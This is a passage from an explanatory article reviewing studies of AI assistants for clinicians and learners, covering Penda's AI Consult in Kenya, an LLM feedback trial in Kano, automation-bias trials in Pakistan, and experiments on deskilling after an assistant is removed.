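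Some of the assistant's errors were odd enough to damage trust. It read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Clinicians told Obong’o and colleagues that it had also mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

### How the automatic checks work

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. When a clinical officer types her notes on a patient's history and examination and then moves to another box on the screen, the record system sends everything she has entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions that summarize Kenyan guidelines and give examples of how to respond. It does the same when she enters the main complaint, orders tests, records a diagnosis and prescribes medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.

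Green puts a tick on the screen. Yellow shows a bell, which the clinical officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window she must acknowledge before continuing. If she has prescribed an antibiotic for what looks like a viral infection, the window might suggest removing it. She can change the prescription, which triggers another check, or leave it as it is.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing and thresholds right. It first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, always trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history mostly don't, because early versions flagged more of them than clinicians could realistically deal with.

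Penda doesn't withdraw AI Consult as a clinician improves, so the tool isn't quite scaffolding. But its help does fade a little, because clinicians who make fewer serious mistakes see fewer red windows. Penda can replace GPT-4o with another model without rebuilding the tool, which gives it some protection if OpenAI raises its prices. For now, Penda relies on an American company for the model and an Indian one for the record system.

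### The 2025 rollout

Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and gave them the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't, across 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse the results.

A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In absolute terms, the figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits instead of 35%, and treatment errors in about 49% instead of 57%. That is a useful improvement, but the panel still found a significant treatment error in about half of visits. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether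 it contained an error.

The panel also had to judge care from the notes alone. In Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) instead used laboratory tests and doctors at the clinic to judge care.

Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how patients felt. When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but over 60% of patients didn't answer. Patients may also be poor judges of their treatment. Those who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only suitable ones (7.9% against 12.3%).

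Penda's safety reports are a stronger reason to have the assistant now, whatever it does to skill. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, logging alerts that they never saw. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the silent checks raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout after alerts recommended oxygen. The alerts didn't always display properly then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers thought both deaths were potentially preventable, though the alerts might not have saved either patient.

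In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenya's national hospital, later warned against celebrating the rollout too early, noting that two studies of AI Consult had produced different results.

### Getting clinicians to use it

Penda's managers relied on one measure, the "left in red" rate, to track whether clinicians were acting on the assistant's advice. This is the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. A high rate means clinicians didn't see the serious alerts, didn't read them or chose not to act on them. At the start, clinicians who could see the alerts did little better than those who couldn't, with rates of 35–40% in both groups.

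In March Penda began promoting the assistant more actively. It appointed a high-performing clinician at each clinic as a peer champion to coach colleagues. Managers sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers, and publicly recognized those who used the tool well. They also asked clinicians who wrote up their notes late to type during the visit, so that alerts about a medicine would appear before the patient took it. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among those without it.

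The reductions in errors, as rated by the panel of doctors, mostly grew as well:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from zero. Coaching is a likely reason for the later improvement, but Penda had also been fixing software problems that delayed the alerts, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. Coaching also didn't reach everyone. Clinicians who were already good at acting on alerts reduced their left-in-red rate to zero, while the rate among those who ignored the most alerts rose again towards the end.

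### Did the clinicians learn anything?

The left-in-red rate measures assisted performance, since it depends on how clinicians respond to the assistant. Korom and colleagues also calculated a "started red" rate, the share of visits in which the first check in any category was red. This rate is closer to a measure of unassisted performance, because the first check judges a piece of work before AI Consult has commented on it. Among clinicians with the assistant, the rate fell from 45% to 35% over eleven weeks. Among clinicians without it, whose records GPT-4o checked without showing them the results, the rate stayed at 45–50%.

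This is the best evidence from Penda that an AI assistant can build skill. The comparison group rules out some other explanations, such as patients being easier to treat in April or Penda making the checks more lenient, because these would have lowered the rate in both groups. There's also no sign that clinicians took less care with their first drafts because the assistant would check them. OpenAI's Karan Singhal, who led the study, told TIME that the learning surprised the team, which hadn't set out to study it.

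Over eleven weeks, clinicians learned what triggers a red alert from GPT-4o, which then graded their work, so the grades may reflect changes in their notes rather than in their care. Suppose a clinician always listens to a child's chest but rarely writes it down. After a few red alerts she starts typing "chest clear", and the alerts stop, though her examination hasn't changed. A less honest colleague could type the same words without listening at all.

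When Korom and colleagues had other OpenAI models rate the notes, the assistant seemed to help more than it did in the doctors' ratings. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 12.7% in the doctors'. The researchers suggest the gap may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

But the colours do track errors in diagnosis and treatment, though not in the choice of tests. Doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% where it was left in green. For treatment the figures were 68% and 34%. Clinicians also didn't lower their rate of red first checks simply by writing more, since notes grew by about 100 characters in the AI group and 90 in the comparison group. Some of the fall in red first checks therefore probably reflects better care, but it's hard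 to tell how much.

The clinician's work isn't fully unassisted at the first check either. By the time GPT-4o first checks a treatment, the clinician has already received comments on the history and diagnosis, and a corrected diagnosis makes it easier to choose the right medicine. Korom and colleagues respond to this by showing that the rate also fell for history-taking alone, which comes first.

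The effect of coaching is harder to separate from that of the assistant. Only clinicians with AI Consult received personal rates, rankings and advice on responding to alerts, and regular coaching from a good colleague might have improved their work without any live alerts. The distinction matters especially to a clinic that wants to buy the software but has nobody to do the coaching. Penda could test the effect of coaching alone by using the silent checks to coach a third group of clinicians who never see an alert during a visit.

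The comparison group wasn't new to AI, since Penda had introduced the button a year earlier. Clinicians may also have been more careful because the red windows were annoying, rather than because they knew more medicine, and that care might not last if the assistant were removed. Nobody removed it to test whether clinicians' own skill had changed.

### A randomized trial of patients' health

Four days after the rollout ended, researchers began a separate trial at all 16 clinics to find out whether AI Consult helped patients get better. Agweyu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They enrolled 9,691 patients, who saw 103 clinical officers, 52 with the assistant and 51 without it.

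The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by, for example, a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted, without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the assistant may have reduced failures.

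An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in two groups, and here a value below 1 favours the assistant. The raw numbers give a ratio of about 1.08, which is slightly against the assistant. Adjustment can reverse the direction when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Here is an invented example with two clinics, one of which sees sicker patients.

| | Failures with the assistant | Failures without it |
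|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics together | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

Treatment fails less often with the assistant at each clinic but more often overall, because most of the patients treated with it are at the clinic where failure is more common. This is Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic means comparing patients only with others at the same clinic.

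The Kenyan groups were uneven in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. This can easily happen when researchers randomize about a hundred officers rather than thousands of patients, and each officer sees many patients at particular clinics. The adjusted figure also accounts for differences between officers, so it is a better guide than the raw percentages.

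The trial doesn't show that the assistant worked. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the confidence interval runs from 13 fewer to one more, so there may have been no effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which now looks unlikely, and they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Estimates favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

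### Better notes, ignored alerts

The clearest benefit was in the notes. Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes higher in the AI group, with the odds of a better rating about 70% higher for each. The headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as an improvement in decisions, which it may well be. But clinicians could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so GPT-4o probably wrote some of the better text, and copied text doesn't show that the clinician learned anything.

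The groups didn't clearly differ on several measures of what clinicians did, as opposed to how well they wrote it up: correct use of antibiotics, incorrect use of malaria drugs, and diagnosis of high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real difference.

The model cost an average of $0.04 per patient. In an analysis the researchers added after the trial, antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group. That saving would more than cover the model's fee, but not necessarily the cost of the engineers, the record system or the coaching.

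Clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the assistant, so its results may be closer to what a clinic would get if it only installed the software.

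A clinician who ignores the assistant may have considered its advice and rejected it, which still exercises her judgement even if she's wrong, or she may have closed the window without reading it and learned nothing. A count of how often people follow advice treats both cases the same.

### The test that is missing

Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, citing a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. They call for research into which designs encourage critical thinking, and perhaps improve skill, and which lead people to stop thinking for themselves. In their trial, they treated learning mainly as something that could distort the results, which is partly why they randomized officers instead of patients.

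PATH, the global health charity that sponsored the trial, summarized the planned outcomes in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). They covered patients' recovery, prescribing, referrals and satisfaction. None measured clinicians' skill without the assistant.

The earlier rollout could also have affected the trial, because some officers in the comparison group may have used the automatic checks until a few days before it began. Agweyu and colleagues don't report how many. If the checks had improved these officers' skills, the comparison group would have performed better, making the assistant look less useful than it was.

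A direct test of skill would be fairly easy to run. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases, drawn from a collection of more than 5,000. Penda could give both groups of officers a set of similar cases, with AI Consult switched off, and have doctors mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. This would show what the officers know without the assistant's help, though not whether they can examine a child.

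The main difficulty is that Penda has only about a hundred clinical officers. With 50 in each group, a single test would reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, which is a large effect. Testing everyone before and after the assistant is introduced would help, because researchers could then account for each officer's initial skill.

Even that wouldn't reveal much about never-skilling, because most of Penda's officers learned to diagnose before AI Consult existed. Researchers would need to follow new graduates who start work with the assistant and compare them with graduates who start without it.

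## Nigeria: health workers deciding which AI advice to follow

Abaluck and colleagues tested an AI assistant in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Like Penda's AI Consult, it comments on a health worker's plan, and she decides what to change. This only helps patients if she can tell good comments from bad ones. The Kano study is unusually good evidence on whether she can, because a doctor also examined every patient.

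### Two plans for each patient

Twenty-one community health extension workers saw 660 patients at two private clinics between January and May 2025. These workers hold a three-year diploma covering prevention, basic treatment and maternal health. They are supposed to work under a nurse or doctor, but in an understaffed public clinic, patients may mainly see one of them.

The worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote down a diagnosis, any tests and the planned treatment. The record system sent these notes to a language model, with instructions to reply briefly, as a senior doctor would, and to suggest only tests the clinic could do. The worker read the reply and revised the plan or left it unchanged. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so neither version of the worker's plan affected the patient's care. The doctor rated both versions,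 usually that evening or the next day, without knowing which was which.

The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. This let them check plans against the patient's condition as well as against a doctor's opinion.

Every patient has both versions of the plan, so a run of easy cases can't make the assistant look good. The researchers had to leave out the ratings from the first few weeks because a software error had always shown doctors the unassisted plan first, and doctors tended to judge the first plan they saw more harshly. That left ratings for about 450 patients.

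The workers would normally have sent 77% of these patients to a doctor, which means many of the cases were beyond their training. The results may therefore apply better to a village clinic with no doctor to refer patients to than to these workers' usual job.

The model is now old. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists it as OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024, although Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) call it GPT-4 in the description of their published data. The team deliberately used it without extra training. In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain that a tool that works "out of the box" is easier to spread to places that have no medical records to train it on.

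### Many changes, little improvement

The workers said the assistant helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters, and 17 of the 19 who answered a final survey said they trusted its advice. After reading its feedback, they changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%.

The doctors saw little difference. They found an error in about 64% of plans before the feedback and 63% after it, and an improvement of more than about four percentage points is unlikely. Slightly fewer plans left out a medicine or an instruction that the patient needed, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The doctors thought the two plans would do equal harm in 51% of cases, and where they had a preference, they chose the assisted plan only slightly more often.

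The study provides weaker evidence about rare, serious mistakes. Doctors estimated how much healthy life each patient would have lost under the health worker's plan compared with the doctor's own, using a scale with worked examples. On this scale, a child loses about 5 hours from an unnecessary antibiotic and 11 weeks from untreated malaria. Under the average unassisted plan, a patient would have lost about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The assistant reduced this loss by an estimated 150 hours, but the confidence interval runs from roughly 840 fewer hours lost to 550 more. The most harmful plans became about one percentage point rarer, which is weak evidence that the assistant prevented a few disasters.

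The assistant also had mixed effects on which laboratory tests the workers ordered. They initially wanted to test 54% of patients for malaria, although it was the dry season and only 2.6% had it. With the assistant they wanted to test 50%, a sensible reduction. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and each set found one new case. One worker read advice to confirm malaria with a test before treating it, then deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the plan would have worked by luck.

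The doctors were also an imperfect standard. They ordered a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients whose results pointed to anaemia, the same number as the health workers did without help, so a plan that differs from the doctor's isn't always worse. But the laboratory results, which don't depend on the doctors' opinions, don't show much improvement either.

### Why readers of the notes preferred the assisted plans

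Three academic physicians in Kano also reviewed 59 of the patients' cases, with two of them reading each case. They found errors in about 63% of the unassisted plans and 48% of the assisted ones. The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients saw no clear difference between the two sets of plans.

The gap seems to be mostly about high blood pressure. In one example from the paper, a woman had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The health worker planned to prescribe naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The assistant advised rechecking the pressure and, if it stayed high, treating it before starting the painkiller. An academic reviewer might consider this the most important advice in the record, since high blood pressure causes strokes, but a doctor who has met such a patient might think that she came about her leg and is unlikely to take a daily pill for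 years.

Abaluck and colleagues don't know whether the academics or the clinic's doctors were right. The academics had more training and may have understood the future risks better, while the doctors had talked to the patients. Patient outcomes can't settle the question, because no patient was treated under either of the worker's plans. The clinic's own view was closer to its doctors' view. It had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, so the academics were rewarding advice that the clinic had mostly asked the model not to give.

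The 59 cases were also unusual. The researchers chose them because the on-site doctor had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The academics' ratings therefore don't show how much the assistant would have helped a typical patient.

Studies that rely on written records also can't show whether the health worker noticed the right things, only whether the plan fits her notes. If she doesn't notice that a child is breathing too fast, she might write "cough, no distress", and the assistant might help her write a plan for a cold. That plan would fit the notes but be wrong for the child. Language models are good at making a plan consistent with the notes, so ratings based on notes alone, such as those from Penda, may make an assistant look more useful than it is.

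Missing information explains less of the disagreement in Kano, because the academics could also read the on-site doctor's notes and the test results. Even so, the two groups agreed barely more often than chance on whether a plan would cause short-term harm. The result of a trial with only one panel of reviewers would have depended on which panel it used.

### Telling good advice from bad

The researchers used GPT-5, a newer model, to list each change that the assistant recommended and to judge whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. The assistant recommended about 3.75 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would have done neither. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and they were only slightly more likely to follow the helpful ones (37%) than the unhelpful ones (34%).

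The overall figures hide some skill, which shows up when the paper's averages are split by type of recommendation:

| Type of recommendation | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Care instructions | 34% | 11% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

The workers could judge advice about medicines and care instructions to some extent, but could barely judge advice about tests. EHA, the company that runs the clinics, teaches its staff when to prescribe malaria drugs and antibiotics, which may have helped. The overall gap is small partly because much of the helpful advice was about the patient's history and examination, where workers mostly ignored the advice, and much of the unhelpful advice was about tests, where they followed it nearly half the time.

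For prescriptions and tests together, the assistant made 0.86 helpful recommendations per patient and 0.92 unhelpful ones. A worker who followed all of them would have ended up slightly further from the doctor's plan. One who could always tell good advice from bad would have made 0.86 useful changes per patient and no harmful ones. The actual workers often couldn't tell, and made 0.43 useful changes and 0.37 harmful ones, a net gain of one useful change for every 16 patients. This calculation relies on GPT-5's sorting and counts every change as equally important, but it largely explains why the doctors saw so little improvement.

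The quality of the advice also depends on the worker's notes. When the researchers replaced the worker's account of the patient's symptoms with the doctor's and ran the model again, its advice about tests improved, but it still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient. A less skilled worker may therefore get worse advice as well as being worse at judging it.

### Does expertise protect people?

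Experts resist bad advice better than novices do, but they still often follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Expertise therefore made little difference to accuracy unless the suggestion was wrong.

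Two trials in Pakistan tested whether training doctors to use AI helps. The doctors in both had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to question a model's answers. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a team led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi gave some of them GPT-4o for a set of written cases, while the others used conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it.

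That gain is far larger than the one in a similar American trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, where doctors with a model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. Both groups in Pakistan took the course, so the trial can't show how much the course contributed, although LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, concludes that such training is essential. The Pakistani doctors also scored much lower without AI than the American doctors did, which left them more room to improve.

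GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors who were using it by 11.5 percentage points, so on average they would have done better to copy its answers. A human check doesn't always improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes other trials in which doctors working with a model didn't clearly outperform the model alone. But copying every answer would also have been a mistake, because the doctors beat the model in 31% of the Pakistani cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs or context that the model seems to have missed.

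In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the team then tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They gave 44 doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given correct advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model.

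These results show that the course didn't make the doctors immune to errors, but the trial probably overstates how badly the errors misled them. Even a doctor who spotted every planted error and solved those cases alone would have lacked the correct advice that the other group received. Some of the 14-point difference is therefore due to missing correct advice rather than believing wrong advice, and the trial can't show how much because it had no group working without AI.

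Another study suggests that citations can lead doctors to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with a model. When the model disagreed with them and cited no source that supported its answer, they accepted 34% of its correct advice and 8% of its wrong advice. When it cited a supporting source, they accepted 77% of its correct advice and 65% of its wrong advice. Citations made them much more willing to take the model's advice, but worse at distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

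Health workers with less training may trust AI even more. India's village health workers, known as ASHAs, receive two to four weeks of training. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible. In their own study, they showed 20 ASHAs a chatbot for practising difficult conversations. Several suggested uses that would make it an authority rather than a practice tool: playing its voice to patients' families or asking it for clinical information.

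The workers in Kano, by contrast, ignored two-thirds of the assistant's recommendations, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The researchers had taught them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. This may have made them more sceptical, but general scepticism doesn't help workers tell good advice from bad. Ten of 18 workers said in the final survey that the assistant had made errors, but workers reported errors in only 0.5% of encounters, perhaps because each report required a written explanation.

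### Business advice in Kenya

In a trial with Kenyan business owners, the same AI assistant seemed to help strong users and harm weak ones. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners in 2023 and gave half of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The others received links to standard training guides. The researchers warned those with the adviser that some of its advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to adopt.

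On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those above the median may have gained over 15%. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the split to which advice the owners acted on. The adviser made weaker owners 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, but had no such effect on stronger owners. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes how stronger owners used the advice. For example, a cybercafé began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash started selling cold drinks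 to waiting customers.

This fits the Kano results, but the trial didn't measure anyone's judgement. An owner might earn little because she has no savings or her shop is on a quiet street, and she might choose discounts because she can't afford new stock. The explanation also came after the results. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues (2024) attributed the losses to weaker owners asking about harder problems. The evidence that the adviser hurt weaker businesses is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did.

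The result seems to conflict with studies in which AI helped the weakest workers most. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, those studies used narrow tasks, such as drafting an email, where people can use most of the output as it is. The weakest users have the most to gain from advice that is nearly always right, even if they can't judge it, but they are the most likely to choose badly when the advice is mixed. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that AI support could particularly help inexperienced clinicians, but accuracy was 62.5% when the AI's suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong.

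Better models should therefore help weaker users considerably, and all the models in the Kano, Pakistani and Kenyan trials date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model would presumably give a health worker in Kano bad advice less often. She would still have to notice that the child was breathing too fast, and if the model's mistakes became rare, she would get less practice at catching them.

### Can people learn to choose better?

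The Kano paper doesn't report whether the workers' unassisted plans improved over time. For each of about 25 to 40 patients, each worker wrote a plan before seeing any feedback, so the published data could be used to compare her first ten unassisted plans with her last ten. But all 21 workers used the assistant, so there is no comparison group, and even a clear improvement might have come from practice or from knowing that a doctor would rate their plans.

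The workers may also have had little chance to learn which advice was good. The paper doesn't mention them being told what the doctor concluded. A worker who added an anaemia test at the assistant's suggestion might not find out that the patient's blood was normal. The Kenyan business owners could at least see their takings, although a bad month could have many causes besides the advice.

David Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to benefit from AI, and that there is some evidence human coaches can help supply it. In Kano, the doctor who examined each patient could have done some of this coaching by going through a few of the day's recommendations with the worker. A remote health post would need a doctor with time to do this by phone.

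Qazi's method of planting errors could also show whether people get better at judging AI advice. Trainers could give health workers practice cases with a few known mistakes in the advice, then a similar set a year later. They should count how much good advice each worker accepts as well as how many errors she catches, because a worker who rejected everything would catch every error.

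## Turkey and Poland: performance after the assistant was removed

The direct test of dependence is to take the assistant away from its users and compare them with people who never had it, because two health workers who both get 75 of 100 cases right with an assistant might get 70 and 40 right without it. Neither the Kenyan nor the Nigerian researchers ran this test.

Records of how people use AI don't settle the question either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses an index that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built from over four million conversations with AI. About 57% of the use was collaborative, and in the other 43% people handed over the task. The paper argues that such records mostly show people using skills they already have, and show much less about whether beginners are learning any.

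Testing people after taking the assistant away can also mislead, because people who have just lost a useful tool may be annoyed or not bother, and could do badly for ten minutes without having lost any skill. A good study would compare them with people who never had the assistant, give everyone a reason to try, and test them again later. Each of the existing studies does only one or two of these.

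### Pupils in Turkey

The best-known experiment on removing the assistant took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty maths classes. The pupils spent four 90-minute sessions reviewing topics from class, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

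Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, describes what each group had for its practice problems. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which looked similar but included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third group had only traditional resources, such as the textbook. All the pupils then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, compared with the group that had no AI:

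| | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If a pupil in that group solved 20 practice problems and scored 50 on the test, a similar pupil with GPT Base would have solved about 30 and scored about 42. One with GPT Tutor would have solved about 45 and scored 50. Judged only by the practice results, both versions would have looked successful.

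*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" while practising. A pupil who asks for the answer to an equation finishes the problem without practising the algebra it was meant to teach. GPT Tutor withheld answers, which made pupils do more of the work. But it also had the teachers' input, so its explanations may have been better, and the trial can't separate these two effects.

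GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, but its effect on skill was roughly zero compared with ordinary practice, even though pupils solved more than twice as many problems with it. Pupils may still have relied on the hints for much of the thinking. The trial covered only six hours of lessons at one school, so it can't show whether the harm from GPT Base would grow over a year or shrink as pupils learned to use it better.

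Teachers may fall into the same habit. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, has since run an experiment with 193 teachers at Turkish private schools. He told FutureEd that he thinks teachers are using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, rather than to improve their work.

### Worse, or just less willing?

The Turkish pupils had the assistant for hours, but Liu and colleagues found worse performance after about ten minutes of use. They ran three experiments, two of them on fractions, recruiting 1,222 American adults in total and analysing the results of 1,058. The assistant, GPT-5, already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning. In the second fraction experiment, the comparison group also lost a panel showing solutions they had already seen, so a sudden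 change in the screen can't easily explain why the AI group did worse.

In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three more without it. Those who started with the assistant got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% for those who never had it. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.73.

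Participants could also skip a question. The group that had lost the assistant skipped 8% of the final reading questions, and the comparison group skipped 1%. Skipping could therefore account for up to seven points of the 13-point gap between the groups. In the second fraction experiment, the skip rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A loss of patience is more plausible than a loss of reading ability, because ten minutes is probably too short a time to lose that ability and five practice questions are probably too few to improve it much. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder by comparison. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems alone never find out what they are capable of.

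Participants received the same payment however many questions they got right, so skipping did not reduce their pay. A nurse treating a sick child has a much better reason to keep thinking, so this kind of loss might be smaller in a clinic. But she can also avoid thinking a case through, for example by prescribing an antibiotic just in case.

In the second fraction experiment, people who asked the assistant for hints did better afterwards than those who mainly asked for answers. About 61% of the people who had the assistant mainly asked for answers. They did about as well as everyone else on a short test at the start, but by the end they scored 11 percentage points lower than they had on that test.

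But the 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Not using the assistant can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the three easy starting questions didn't detect the difference. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

### Programmers learning a new library

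Asking for explanations also seemed to protect learning in an experiment with 52 programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave them two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution, and the others had only web search and the instructions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

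The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, and Anthropic, which supported the research, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. But 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Missing out on this skill is worrying because people need it to check the assistant's work. The health workers in Kano had a similar problem when they couldn't tell good advice from bad.

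Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
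| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people in the last three rows, half of those in the table, learned about as much as the programmers without AI. But these groups are tiny (the 86% is an average of two people), and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better at learning libraries. The people in the third row were the slowest and did worst on the quiz. They put a lot of effort into getting help, but little of it went into understanding the errors.

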